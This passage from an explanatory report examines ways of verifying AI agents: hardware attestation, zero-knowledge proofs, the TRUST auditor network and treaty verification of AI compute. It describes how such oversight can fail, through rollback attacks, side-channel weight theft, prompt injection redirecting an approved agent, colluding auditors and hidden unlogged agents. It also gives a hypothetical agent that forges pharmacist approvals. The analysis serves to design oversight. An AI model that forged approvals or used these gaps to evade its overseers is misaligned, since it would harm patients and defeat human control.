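The accuracy of all these records depends on the software that writes them. If the hospital installed a version of the agent that skips the pharmacist and writes false approvals, the signatures would still be valid and the tree intact, so an outsider would need some way to check which program had run.

Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the machine and from the people who administer it.

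1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip hashes it.
3. The chip signs a report containing that hash.
4. The overseer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it approved.

The overseer can do this without seeing any patient's record. Evidence can get the top grade on the scale of auditor independence described earlier only with this kind of hardware.

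The protection slows AI chips fairly little. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites tests in which it reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, and by less when the chips handled many requests together. The paper also cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations had such hardware in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it. The survey covered computing of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how many AI agents run this way.

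Protecting a whole agent is much harder than protecting a model, because the model may run inside the protected area while the document store and the pharmacy system stay outside. Forough and colleagues found no widely established design that covers the whole path. Without extra safeguards, an operator might also restore the program to an older saved state, so that approved code runs with last month's dose limits. Timing and memory use can also leak secrets. In 2026, researchers attacked a popular method for speeding up partly protected models and recovered the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

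An approved program can still do the wrong thing. A prompt injection can redirect an agent without changing its code, and the chip's report would show nothing wrong. The overseer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, since anyone who obtained its secret keys could sign false reports. Nine commercial customers might accept that risk, but a government that regards the manufacturer's home country as an adversary probably would not.

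### Proving an answer without showing the log

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would be right twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

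A proof like this could let the overseer check a hospital's answer to a federated query without being able to recalculate it. The hospital would report that 42 of its 3,500 orders exceeded the limit, and prove that the agreed program gives this result when run on the records under its published root. To give a false answer, it would need to have falsified the log before publishing the root. The proof would not reveal anyone's dose or weight.

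Making a proof takes far more computing than running the program. That may be acceptable for a count of a few thousand orders, but a large language model performs billions of calculations for each word it produces. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites earlier researchers who judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for checking how developers train large models. Two related methods compute on encrypted or divided data, and Forough and colleagues put their overhead at a factor of 100 to 10,000.

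According to *Toward High-Assurance AI*, verifiable computation and hardware attestation exist in partial form, but neither is ready for production use with the most advanced models. The paper distinguishes three kinds of claims: what a program executed, whether it has a particular property, and whether it is safe in the real world. The hospital's proof would support a claim about what the program executed, but it would not show that 15 mg per kilogram was the right limit.

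### TRUST: auditors who vote

Huang and colleagues use several of these tools in TRUST, their proposed network of auditors for checking the reasoning that an AI model writes out before its answer.

1. Software divides the reasoning into small steps and encrypts each one.
2. Programs check the arithmetic, language models check ordinary reasoning, and human experts check the hardest steps. Auditors put down a deposit, and those with larger deposits are likelier to be chosen.
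3. Each auditor publishes a salted hash of a vote and reveals the vote only after the others have committed theirs, so nobody can copy.
4. A step passes if auditors with at least 66% of the group's deposits approve it.
5. Auditors who vote with the outcome earn a reward, and those who vote against it may lose money.
6. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, stores the verdicts and the root of a hash tree. The encrypted reasoning stays elsewhere.

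A typical audit without human experts takes about 7.5 seconds. In tests, TRUST was 72.4% accurate, which was 4% to 18% above the alternatives, and it still worked when 20% of the participants were corrupt. But it was wrong more than a quarter of the time, which would be far too often for medication orders.

The voting protects well against one dishonest auditor, but less well against a mistake that many auditors share. Suppose five language models with equal deposits check a faulty step, and each has a 5% chance of missing the fault, the error rate Huang and colleagues give for such auditors. The step passes only if at least four miss the fault. This happens about once in 33,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but once in 20 if all five make the same mistakes.

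Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independence and suggest choosing models from different families. This may help only a little, because AI judges from different families were far from independent in the experiment described earlier.

The payments have a related weakness, because a vote counts as "correct" if it agrees with the outcome. In the paper's example, an honest expert who errs 30% of the time earns an average of 3 units per step, and somebody who always votes wrongly loses 4. But if colluding auditors held two-thirds of a group's deposits, they would collect the rewards and the honest auditors would pay the penalties. An expert could also lose money for pointing out that a model had skipped a patient's age if nobody else had noticed.

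TRUST therefore mostly changes whom users have to trust. They no longer depend on any single auditor, but they depend on whoever holds most of the deposits, on the makers of the models that vote, and on the software that divides up the reasoning. Auditors can miss errors that span several steps because each sees only a fragment. Huang and colleagues also expect that wealthy participants may come to dominate, so they propose a cap on deposits. Users must also trust the operator's submission, because a root on a blockchain shows that nobody changed the reasoning later, not that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

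The nine operators would have a more immediate problem with European rules on data transfers. A hospital would find it hard to comply if it sent fragments of patients' records, even encrypted ones, to auditors around the world.

### Rival states that share no logs

Suppose two rival states agree that no AI agent may release a weapon without human approval. Neither will show the other its logs, and neither trusts the other's chips.

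Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. Before a state dismantles a warhead, an inspector needs to know that the warhead is real, but detailed measurements of its radiation would reveal its design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed a partial answer called an information barrier. A detector inside a sealed box measures the object, and a computer compares the result with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The box displays only a green or red light.

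Both sides have to trust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light. As a safeguard, the host can supply several identical boxes, and the inspector picks one at random to use and another to take apart.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge version in which the detectors never record the secret. The host preloads them with the negative of the image a real warhead would produce in a neutron beam. A real warhead fills in the negative and leaves a uniform result, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector chooses which preloaded detectors go with which object, so the host cannot prepare a special negative for a fake.

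The two states could copy the information barrier for AI by having a sealed computer read the logs and show a green light if every weapon release had a human approval. This would protect a state's secrets but give the other state no reason to believe the log, because a state can write whatever it wants in its own log, whereas it cannot easily fake the radiation from a warhead. A state could also run a second agent that had no log at all.

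Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore focus on things that are hard to hide or invent, such as chips, buildings and electricity. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms based on computing hardware, and the table gives his ratings for six of them.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | What equipment a site contains | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a site does large-scale computing | Usable now, but only roughly |
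| Timed signals to chips | Approximately where a chip is | Near-term |
| Meters on chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | That a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training | That all parties agreed before a run began | Speculative |

Timed signals work because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip takes two thousandths of a second to answer a coded challenge from a server, it can be at most 300 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years.

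In a proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record their hashes. Inspectors could later repeat parts of the training from one saved copy and check whether the result matched the next. They would need to do this on a computer that both states trusted, which brings back the problem of the sealed box.

Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in the few companies whose cooperation makes the idea practical. He recommends hardware that reveals tampering, on the model of IAEA inspections, because a state with physical access to its chips could probably defeat any tamper-proofing. He based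 his ratings on published work, not tests, and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed.

Nearly all of these mechanisms measure how much computing a state does and where, mainly while it trains a model. A trained agent needs far less computing and might run on a few chips inside a military base. A rival using the tools that Ansari rates as usable now could check that a declared data centre exists, draws a plausible amount of power and contains the equipment it should, but not whether anyone had approved the release of a weapon.
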